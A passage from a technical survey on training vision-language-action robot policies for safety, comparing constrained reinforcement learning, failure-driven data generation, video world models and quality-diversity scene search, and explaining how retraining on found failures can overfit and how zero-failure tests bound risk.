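On familiar tasks, the guard reduces the rate of unsafe events by 59.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. On new tasks, it prevents about half of the unsafe events and interrupts more harmless work. The guard completes only half of the loop, because the robot doesn't learn a safer way to do the task. If a glass stands beside the cup, the guarded arm may stop before it hits the glass, but it won't learn to reach around it. A guard is still worth having, because it can act on a policy that the builder can't retrain, and stopping is often the right response to a knife.

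### A budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning retrains the policy itself. SafeVLA, a method published in 2025 by a team that included several of the researchers behind RedVLA, applies it to VLAs. The policy receives a task reward r and a separate safety cost c at each step, and training solves

max_π E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where d is the budget, the highest average cost allowed. To solve this, the algorithm turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

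min_λ≥0 max_π E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ)] + λd.

If the average cost is over budget, λ rises, and if it is under budget, λ falls, but never below zero. The builder decides how many collisions to allow instead of guessing how many points to deduct for each one.

Training with a budget still requires a search for hazards. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget d is 0.01, or one collision per 100 runs. At full speed, the delivery robot collides in 1 run in 10,000 under p, which is well within budget, so λ falls to zero and collisions no longer affect training. If people step out in half of the training runs, going fast causes a collision in 5% of all training runs. That is five times the budget, so λ rises. The robot's caution therefore depends on both d and the training distribution q.

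Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that this kind of penalty is too soft. It limits the average cost, so a policy can stay within that limit and still have an occasional serious accident. It also applies everywhere, which can make the robot too careful where nothing is wrong. λ can also oscillate. When half of the training runs contain a step-out, slowing down loses the delivery robot 2 points per run and avoids 0.05 collisions, so it is worthwhile once λ exceeds 40. When λ passes 40, the robot slows down and the collisions stop, so λ drifts back below 40 and the robot speeds up again.

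ShieldVLA replaces the single weight with a judgement about each situation. If ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, positive when safe and negative when not, then

V(s) = max_π minₜ γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

is the smallest margin in the rest of the run, with later margins discounted, if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that no policy can avoid a violation, so V shows whether the situation is still solvable. A critic learns to estimate this value for each action. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, it ignores the task and changes the action to raise the safety value.

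Camera images don't come with safety margins, so Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. They calibrated a weighted sum of the answers against one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened.

They compared methods in five simulated environments. The table gives the average safety cost per run and, in brackets, the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation.

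| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 45.7 (8%) | 2.66 (22%) | 1.3 (32%) |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 22.2 (30%) | 14.6 (34%) | 6.9 (54%) |
| Household robot, finding a place | 13.2 (45%) | 1.82 (59%) | 1.44 (68%) |
| Household robot, fetching | 14.1 (15%) | 8.98 (34%) | 5.5 (49%) |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 45.0 (10%) | 13.4 (34%) | 3.5 (45%) |

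SafeVLA reduced harm in every environment, so soft penalties do help, but ShieldVLA reduced it further. Tayal and Nambi report an average further reduction of 57%, but the five reductions in the table average about 47%. Because a run counts as a success only if it is also safe, the results don't measure ordinary task performance separately from safety.

One of ShieldVLA's own tests weakens the argument against penalties. The test, on the small wheeled robot, kept ShieldVLA's critic but used it as an ordinary penalty with an adjustable weight. This version had a safety cost of 7.8, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA and 6.9 for the full method. Most of the improvement in safety therefore seems to come from the critic's better danger signal. The switch between safety and reward mainly increased safe successes, from 33% to 54%.

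In another test, the critic learned from a cruder signal, a plain collision/no-collision label. The arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its safe successes also fell, from 45% to 25%. Tayal and Nambi think that a label with no gradation makes the method overcautious, so it intervenes too early.

The ShieldVLA paper also acknowledges that its method needs plenty of experience close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare. A search like RedVLA's could supply that experience, but ShieldVLA trains on whatever its policy happens to encounter.

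### Supplying the missing demonstration

A builder can also keep training by imitation and produce the examples that were missing. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, automate this with a language-model agent, GPT-6 Astra, that writes programs for a simulated robot:

1. Run the policy and collect its failures.
2. Have the agent group the failures by cause, and write two programs for each group. One finds the moment of failure in a recorded run, and the other completes the step that went wrong.
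3. Restore the simulator to that moment, or to a slightly earlier one from which the robot can still avoid the failure.
4. Make altered copies of the state by shifting the robot or the objects while keeping the same kind of failure.
5. Run the second program from all of these states, and keep only the runs that succeed.
6. Fine-tune the policy on these runs and the original demonstrations in equal parts, then start again.

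The equal mix is meant to prevent forgetting. After two rounds, the success rate had risen from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin's 50 two-armed tabletop tasks, from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks, and from 23% to 34% on six long household tasks. Qi and colleagues ran all of this in simulation and measured task success, not harm.

The second round shows why the search has to be repeated. The programs for finding failures correctly identified at least 94% of the original policy's failures. Without changes, they identified only 54% to 72% of the updated policy's failures, because it failed in different ways. Uesato and colleagues expected this weakness in a predictor trained on earlier versions of a policy. After the agent revised the programs, they identified at least 93%.

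The corrections also need to be consistent. In a trash-pickup task, the original policy succeeded in 42.5% of 40 test runs. Training on a separate agent-written solution for every failure cut the success rate to 20%, apparently because similar situations came with conflicting examples. Training instead on one shared solution per group of failures, with altered copies, gave a success rate of 58%. With only 40 runs each, the improvement over the original policy could be due to chance, but the gap between 20% and 58% is too large to be explained that way.

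To teach a robot caution, the demonstrations would have to begin before any harm occurs. A robot that drops a can may learn to pick it up again and still complete the run successfully, but it can't undo scalding somebody. The builder would also have to reject any demonstration that reached the goal by an unsafe route.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on choosing which failures to collect data for. It starts with a limited set of runs under different lighting, colours and objects, each labelled as a success or a failure. A network places these conditions on a map where those with similar outcomes lie close together. A second policy then learns to move around the map towards failures, judging each point by its nearest labelled neighbour. This search needs no further robot runs, which helps when the robot's own policy is slow.

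Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned a lifting policy on the failures that the search ranked highest, which raised its score from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all the known failures raised it to only 85.5%, with about seven times as much data. The search could also rank unseen conditions, with 61% to 80% accuracy in simulation. But it is unlikely to identify a hazard unlike anything in the labelled runs, because that hazard has no useful neighbour on the map. The study measured only task success, and although it diagnosed several VLAs, the retrained policy was an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy.

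### Steering away from failed actions

*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) presents a method for training on failures without demonstrating the right action. It works on VLAs that, like π0, turn random noise into a motion through a series of small steps. At each step the network predicts a direction, v. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls v towards demonstrated motions but never pushes it away from bad ones.

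Their simulator, a copy of the real workspace, runs the policy and divides each task into phases, such as reaching, grasping and placing. Every recorded step gets a label y between −1 and 1. In a failed run, the phase where things went wrong gets −1, while completed phases get a label that depends on how far the run progressed. Training then compares two directions on either side of the old one:

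v⁺ = v_old + β(v − v_old) and v⁻ = v_old − β(v − v_old),

loss = log(1 + exp(½ × y × (E⁺ − E⁻))).

E⁺ and E⁻ measure how far each direction is from the step that the robot's network actually took, and β sets how far apart the two directions are. Suppose the old policy was heading straight on, and random exploration bent one step to the left. Training then bends the policy to the left if the label is positive and to the right if it is negative. Going right may still be unsafe, since the failed run shows only that left went badly.

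They tested the results on a real Franka arm that had to place a block on a coaster, sweep a cube into a dustpan and plug in a connector. These are the success rates for π0.5 over 90 runs per condition:

| Training | Familiar conditions | New lighting, background and positions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 56.7% | 41.1% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| Steering away from failures | 84.4% | 72.2% |

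Both kinds of practice in the simulator helped a lot. Their results differed by only three or four runs out of 90, which could easily be chance. Removing the 50 real demonstrations from training lowered success under new conditions by 10% to 13%.

Chen and colleagues measured only task success. The method could probably be adapted to cover harm by assigning −1 to the moment the robot breaks a safety rule, even if it goes on to finish the task. A person already has to define the phases for every task, so writing the safety rules would be similar work.

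### Searching inside a video model

All of these methods rely on a simulator that somebody has to build, with a model of every object. A learned video simulator could avoid much of this work. It takes the current camera image and the robot's planned motion, and generates a video predicting what the camera would see next.

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes safety training for a VLA inside such a model. The researchers adapted Wan 2.2, an open video generator, to predict eight control steps at a time. From each starting image and instruction, the policy produces 16 imagined runs. One network judges from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step, and the average of the 16 highest estimates becomes the run's cost. Each run is then scored by

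A = A_r − η × A_c,

where A_r and A_c say how far its reward and cost are above the group's average, in standard deviations. The weight η rises when the average cost exceeds a budget and falls otherwise, much like λ in SafeVLA.

The policy was tested on LIBERO tasks with an added obstacle. In training, the obstacle was near the target object. The tests also included new scenes where the obstacle was further away but in the arm's path.

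| Training | Success, obstacle near target | Success without a collision | Success, obstacle in path (new) | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

In the familiar scenes, SafeDojo had 8.25 percentage points more collision-free successes than SafeVLA. With either method, about 17% of the successful runs included a collision, so SafeDojo's advantage came from finishing more tasks rather than finishing them more safely. For the policy trained only on safe demonstrations, 25% of the successful runs included a collision. In the new scenes, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were practically equal.

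On a real Franka, SafeDojo's policy completed 76% of runs across five tasks, and 70% without a collision. These were the best averages of the methods tested, although *SafeDojo* advises caution because there were few trials. Task success and speed didn't drop, but every simulated test scene contained an obstacle, so the results don't show whether the policy became slower or more hesitant when there was nothing to avoid.

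The video model learned what a collision looks like from simulated examples. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained it and the contact predictor on 1,500 runs from an ordinary simulator, half of which contained a collision. The hazard wasn't rare in that data or in the test scenes. On imagined runs from held-out data, the predictor ranked a step with contact above one without it 91% to 97% of the time. This is a good result, but it is little evidence of how the predictor would handle kinds of harm that were missing from the 750 collisions.

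It also judges danger from the planned actions and the state before each chunk of motion, not from the predicted accident, so the video doesn't have to show the impact correctly. In a test on one task, judging from the predicted future alone cut collision-free successes from 48% to 36%. Errors still build up over a long run, because each prediction starts from the one before it. The contact label is also only yes or no, so brushing a box counts the same as striking it hard.

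A builder can catch a video model's false accidents more easily than the accidents it misses. If the model predicts a collision that wouldn't happen, the builder can rerun the scene in a physics simulator, or with a dummy in front of the real robot, and discard it. If the model shows a person stepping aside who would really have been hit, the search returns no scene to rerun. Video generators learn mostly from what people film, and people rarely film a robot arm pouring coffee over somebody's hand. A builder can use a video model to suggest dangerous scenes, but shouldn't take an empty search as evidence of safety until someone has compared predicted accidents with staged ones for the hazard being searched for.

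## Overfitting to the failures that were found

After a round of training, the builder can rerun the scenarios the search found and count how many still end badly. This count can improve much more than the robot's safety does. Suppose, as before, that the delivery robot collides in 1 in 10,000 runs, and that these collisions come from three regions of the scenario space. The search finds only the two kinds of step-out, and training cuts collisions there by 95%. The table gives collisions per 100,000 runs.

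| Region | Before training | After training | After training, if hard braking adds collisions behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps out from the left | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A person steps out from the right | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A person follows close behind | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 1.45 | 5.45 |
| Fall in total risk | | 85.5% | 45.5% |

In the last column, the robot has learned to avoid step-out collisions by braking hard, which makes it five times as likely to collide with somebody behind it. Total risk then falls by less than half, but a test on the found failures shows a 95% improvement in both cases. More training on step-outs would hardly help, because eliminating step-out collisions would still leave 5 collisions per 100,000 runs.

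### Four effects and how to detect them

A policy can pass the test on found failures without becoming much safer in at least four ways:

| Effect | At the blind corner | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising particular scenarios | The robot brakes only for step-outs at the distances it practised. | New scenarios from the same region |
| Moving the failure elsewhere | The robot brakes so hard that the person behind collides with it. | A new search against the retrained policy |
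| Forgetting ordinary tasks | The robot spills drinks in an empty corridor. | Ordinary runs drawn from p |
| Satisfying only the harms that were scored | The robot's body stays clear of people, but its tray hits them. | A harm score that played no part in training |

Memorising alone can undo much of the improvement. If collisions in new step-outs fall by only 60%, and nothing changes behind the robot, total risk falls by 54% instead of 85.5%. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, for example, stopped falling from its old poses but still fell from others. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* argues that VLA benchmarks often reward memorisation too, because high-scoring models can ignore a change in meaning yet fail after a trivial change to the scene.

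In the ANYmal tests, the robot may have scuffed its feet because it had learned to avoid only the harms counted in the safety cost, which left out the feet. Rerunning the found failures can't reveal this problem if the builder scores them with the same cost.

### Errors at the edge of a hazard

There is evidence that safety training can damage ordinary behaviour. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to follow a person from about a metre away. A small network turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands. The safety rule was that the robot must not drive forward when something was within 20 cm of its front.

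They didn't train on individual failures. They defined 240 sets of laser readings, D₁ to D₂₄₀, in which driving forward was forbidden, and trained the network to minimise

average error on demonstrations + λ × average over i of [the largest error anywhere in Dᵢ].

They calculated an upper limit on the largest error, which let them guarantee that the finished network would never drive forward in response to any reading in these sets. At level 1, the rule applied only when three neighbouring laser beams detected the obstacle. Level 2 required only one beam, and level 3 also covered a wider range of readings from the other beams.

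| Safety training | Accuracy on new readings | Real-world scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without safety training passed every scenario, but the researchers could construct a laser reading that made it drive towards a large object 10 cm away. The level 1 and level 2 networks were immune to this, but they failed only while driving forward, for example around boxes or along a narrow hallway, where harmless readings look similar to forbidden ones. Similarly, a delivery robot that learns to stop for people in its path might also stop for somebody standing harmlessly against the wall.

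Seven scenarios are a small test. The level 3 network was only 57.3% accurate on its training data, so it hadn't learned the basic task. The paper's theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the average error is at least as high outside the forbidden sets as inside them, but not that safety training raised the error outside.

A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger networks and newer training methods would help. In one experiment, networks steered a simulated car from camera images. Some had adversarial training, which altered the pixels slightly to cause errors. Most networks trained without these attacks completed all 200 test runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. None of the networks trained on strong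 attacks could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the networks worse in autumn and night scenes, which weren't in the training data, so practice with one kind of disturbance didn't prepare them for another.

They conclude that the loss in ordinary performance still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. However, their largest gesture-recognition network, with 304 million parameters, improved on both measures. Training on strong attacks, combined with a method that also disturbs the network's weights, raised its accuracy under attack from 20.8% to 89.7% and its accuracy on newly collected images from 85.9% to 88.9%. A smaller network trained in the ordinary way still did best on those images, at 94.1%. VLAs are larger still, so the results from small networks may overstate the problem for them.

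### How much of the damage comes from the hazards?

Fine-tuning can erase skills even if it includes no hazards. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, ran the comparison needed to separate the two causes. They first trained simulated legged robots on recorded runs, then let them practise with simulated motor faults that changed each joint's torque by up to 30%, or 50% for a four-legged robot called Ant. An evolutionary search found the most damaging faults for the original policy. These are the results for a one-legged hopper, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100:

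| Training | No faults | Random faults | Worst faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
| Plus practice without faults | 88.5 | 78.5 | 16.7 |
| Plus practice with random faults | 102.5 | 95.8 | 57.4 |
| Plus practice with the worst faults | 84.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 |

Further training with the worst faults lowered the hopper's ordinary score by about 27 points, but further training without faults lowered it by 23, so most of the drop seems to have come from the extra training rather than the faults. Ant's ordinary score, however, rose from 119.9 to 130.0 after training with the worst faults, and its score under those faults rose from −21.0 to 91.6.

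Ayabe and colleagues also tried changing the probability of a fault, q, during training. A linear schedule raised q steadily. An adaptive one used the rule

new q = q + η × (change in the policy's smoothed test score),

with q kept between 0 and 1. Faults become more common while the policy is improving and less common when it gets worse. The researchers set the linear schedule so that both gave the same average exposure to faults. The hopper's ordinary scores were:

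| Schedule | 1 million steps | 2 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95.1 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| Adaptive | 100.2 | 75.0 | 97.5 |

After 3 million steps, the adaptive schedule had better ordinary scores than the linear schedule for all three robots and similar scores under the worst faults. Ayabe and colleagues say it prevents the loss of ordinary performance, but at 2 million steps the hopper's ordinary score was worse than at any point listed for the linear schedule. A builder who stopped there would have chosen the wrong schedule. It would be safer to test the policy under ordinary conditions throughout training and reload a saved version if its score dips, as HORIZON does.

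### Searching for different kinds of failure

Quality-diversity search sorts scenarios into cells by kind and looks for a dangerous one in each cell. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, used it to find scenes in which VLAs fail at tabletop tasks. Their method, Q-DEG, works as follows:

1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes by changing 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colours. If a change contradicts the instruction, for example by separating a bowl from the plate it should be next to, an optimiser makes the smallest repair that fixes it.
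2. The VLA attempts each scene four times. The failure rate F is the share of failed attempts, except that the algorithm sets F to zero if all four fail.
3. The algorithm compresses the VLA's internal activations at the start of the runs into two numbers, which place the scene in one of 100 × 100 cells. Scenes that the VLA processes differently should land in different cells.
4. The scene scores F − t, minus a penalty for any repair. The cell's threshold t starts at zero and becomes 0.9t + 0.1 × max(F, t) after each scene.
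5. CMA-ES moves towards high-scoring scenes. If it gets stuck, it restarts from the scene with the highest failure rate in one of the occupied cells.

If the VLA fails three times out of four in a scene from an empty cell, the scene scores 0.75. After four such scenes in that cell, a fifth scores only 0.49, so the search gains more from a scene in another empty cell, even if the VLA fails there only half the time. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search to vary the wording of instructions, which Q-DEG leaves fixed.

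Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA to imitate its own shortest successful run in each scene where it had both failed and succeeded. They added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting.

The rule in step 2 keeps only solvable scenes without needing an expert to check them, but it also discards many useful hazards. If the policy avoids a collision only once in ten attempts, there is a 66% chance that all four attempts fail and the algorithm gives the scene no credit. The opposite problem occurs with the delivery robot, which hits the person in 1 in 10 step-outs. There is a 66% chance that four attempts include no collision and the scene looks safe.

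Choosing the shortest successful run could also make a robot less cautious. At the blind corner, the robot in that run probably kept going at full speed and happened to miss the person. A builder who wants caution should choose the successful run with the largest safety margin, or demonstrate a slower run.

### Testing each policy on the other searches

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes near the default scene and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failures. Each search had 3,200 runs. They held out a fifth of each search's scenes from training and tested every policy on all three held-out sets and on the ordinary tasks. The table gives success rates, and its column headings name the search that supplied the fine-tuning scenes.

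| VLA | Test scenes | No fine-tuning | Random | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Ordinary | 96.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| | Random | 29.2% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 48.7% |
| | CMA-ES | 27.9% | 38.5% | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| | Q-DEG | 54.8% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| | Random | 56.3% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| | CMA-ES | 45.8% | 52.5% | 48.3% | 75.8% |
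| | Q-DEG | 47.2% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| | Random | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| | CMA-ES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| | Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

π0-FAST gives the clearest example of overfitting. After training on failures from CMA-ES, it did slightly worse on held-out failures from the same search, and its success on ordinary tasks fell by 14 points. The drop from 27.9% to 24.8% could be chance, since 3,200 runs cover only 800 scenes and the test used at most a fifth of those, with four attempts each. The drop on ordinary tasks comes from 500 runs and is much too large for that. Zhao and colleagues suggest that policies trained on less varied scenes overcommit to a narrow range of failures.

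Diversity seems to help, but how much varies widely between models. Averaged over the four test sets, Q-DEG beat CMA-ES by about 11 points on π0-FAST and 14 on OpenVLA-OFT, but by less than 2 on π0.5. However, random search did better than Q-DEG on the CMA-ES scenes with π0-FAST, and on both the random scenes and the ordinary tasks with OpenVLA-OFT. CMA-ES did best on its own scenes with π0.5.

All nine fine-tuned policies got worse at ordinary tasks, so adding 10% of the original data didn't prevent forgetting. Zhao and colleagues consider Q-DEG's losses minor compared with its gains, but that depends on how often the unusual scenes occur under p. If those scenes resemble an equal mix of the three search sets, they must make up about 49% of π0-FAST's work before Q-DEG raises its overall success rate. The figure is 13% for π0.5 and 9% for OpenVLA-OFT. A builder might accept a lower success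 rate to prevent injuries, but these experiments measured only whether the robot finished the task.

In a small trial on a real Kinova arm, each policy made 20 attempts at each of two tasks that required reaching for the correct bowl. The policy trained with Q-DEG reached the target more consistently than the others. On one task, the original policy often went to an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, while the policy trained on CMA-ES failures often ended up to the lower right. Training on those failures seems to have changed where the arm missed without eliminating the error.

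### Protecting old skills and searching again

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to add more ordinary data. Besides using an equal mix, Qi and colleagues keep the corrections from every earlier round so that later repairs don't erase them. An equal mix seems safer than a 10% share, but nobody has compared the two on the same robot and failures. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) instead merges the parameters of the fine-tuned policy with those of the original generalist. It reports that the merged policies can often recover from mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, where the fine-tuned ones fail completely. However, the merged policies sometimes repeat a failed grasp until time runs out, which a robot shouldn't do near a person's hand.

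If training has moved a failure, more ordinary data can't reveal it, so the builder has to search again. The driving results for CAT suggest that searching again is worth the effort, since attacks updated as the policy changed reduced crashes more than attacks generated once. *F4R* (2026) describes a sensible routine for real robots. After each repair, the researchers test the policy on its previous failures and on new configurations, then add any failures they find to the next round.

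*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that improves a robot's code library rather than a trained policy. A language-model agent invents simulated tasks to expose weaknesses, picks one weakness to fix, and rechecks the library on tasks it could already do. Several copies of this process run in parallel to look for different weaknesses. When the researchers removed individual parts of the system, performance fell most without the parallel copies or the rechecks.

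The library was tested on seven held-out tasks of each kind, in a second simulator with different physics. The agent couldn't inspect that simulator, but it had five trial runs per task to adapt. On barcode scanning, the full system succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 24% without the simulated search for weaknesses. This supports repeated and varied searching, but the result may not carry over to a VLA, because editing code may cause less forgetting than changing a network's parameters.

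### Keeping failures for the test

Testing the policy on random held-out scenarios from the regions already found shows whether it has memorised its training scenarios, but not whether it has learned anything broader. To test that, the builder can hold out a whole type of failure. Suppose the delivery robot trains only on people stepping out from the left. If collisions with people stepping out from the right also fall, from 3 to perhaps 0.5 per 100,000 runs, the robot has probably learned something general about people at corners. If they stay at 3, it has learned only about people from the left. After this test, the builder can train the final policy on both sides.

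*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) applies this kind of test to learned simulators by leaving one type of disturbance out of training at a time. The paper had only seven recorded failures for objects that slip while the robot carries them, too few for a reliable result. Rare hazards will often have this problem, so the builder may need to run a separate search to fill the test set.

Scenes from a search method that played no part in training provide a stricter test. Fine-tuning π0.5 with Q-DEG raised its success by 43.8 points on held-out scenes from Q-DEG, but by only 10.7 points on scenes from random search and 3.0 on those from CMA-ES. OpenVLA-OFT gained 22 points on scenes from both Q-DEG and random search, and 30 on those from CMA-ES, so held-out failures from the training search don't always overstate a policy's improvement.

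All of these test scenes came from searches against the original VLAs, so they can't show whether fine-tuning created new failures. A builder should run the reserved search on the finished policy. If the builder then trains on the failures this search finds, the next test needs a different search or at least fresh ordinary runs.

### What a test without failures proves

The 3/n rule follows from a short calculation. Let P be the policy's failure rate under p. The chance that n independent runs drawn from p contain no failure is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

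(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − P) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small P, ln(1 − P) is approximately −P, so P ≈ 3/n.

If 100,000 runs produce no collisions, the bound on the collision rate is 3 per 100,000 runs. In the three-region example, a robot with a rate of 5.45 per 100,000 would pass this test only 0.4% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.45 would pass 23% of the time, so even the better robot will usually have at least one collision. The test takes 50 minutes with a thousand simulated copies running in parallel and half a minute per run.

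The bound doesn't apply to runs chosen by a search. A search might run 100,000 step-outs without a collision and never put anybody behind the robot, so those runs would give no evidence about the third region. The runs also aren't independent, because the search uses earlier results to choose later scenarios. It may run thousands of near-copies of one safe scene.

A builder can still bound the failure rate under p using runs from a hazard-heavy distribution q, if they choose q before the test and keep it fixed. If n independent runs from q contain no failures, the failure rate under q is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Each scenario is at most w times as likely under p as under q, where w is the largest value of p/q, so the failure rate under p is below 3w/n. If half the runs contain step-outs, w is about 2 and the bound is 6/n, twice as loose as for runs drawn from p. The bound on the rate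 of step-out collisions alone is much tighter, at 0.006/n, because p/q is only 0.002 for scenarios with step-outs.

Repeating the test until the robot has no failures also invalidates the bound. A robot that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-run test by luck. If the builder tests it, then retrains and retests it 13 times without making it any safer, it has a 51% chance of passing at least one of the 14 tests. A builder who plans up to k tests can allow for this by using ln(k/0.05)/n as the bound, which is about 5.6/n for 14 tests.
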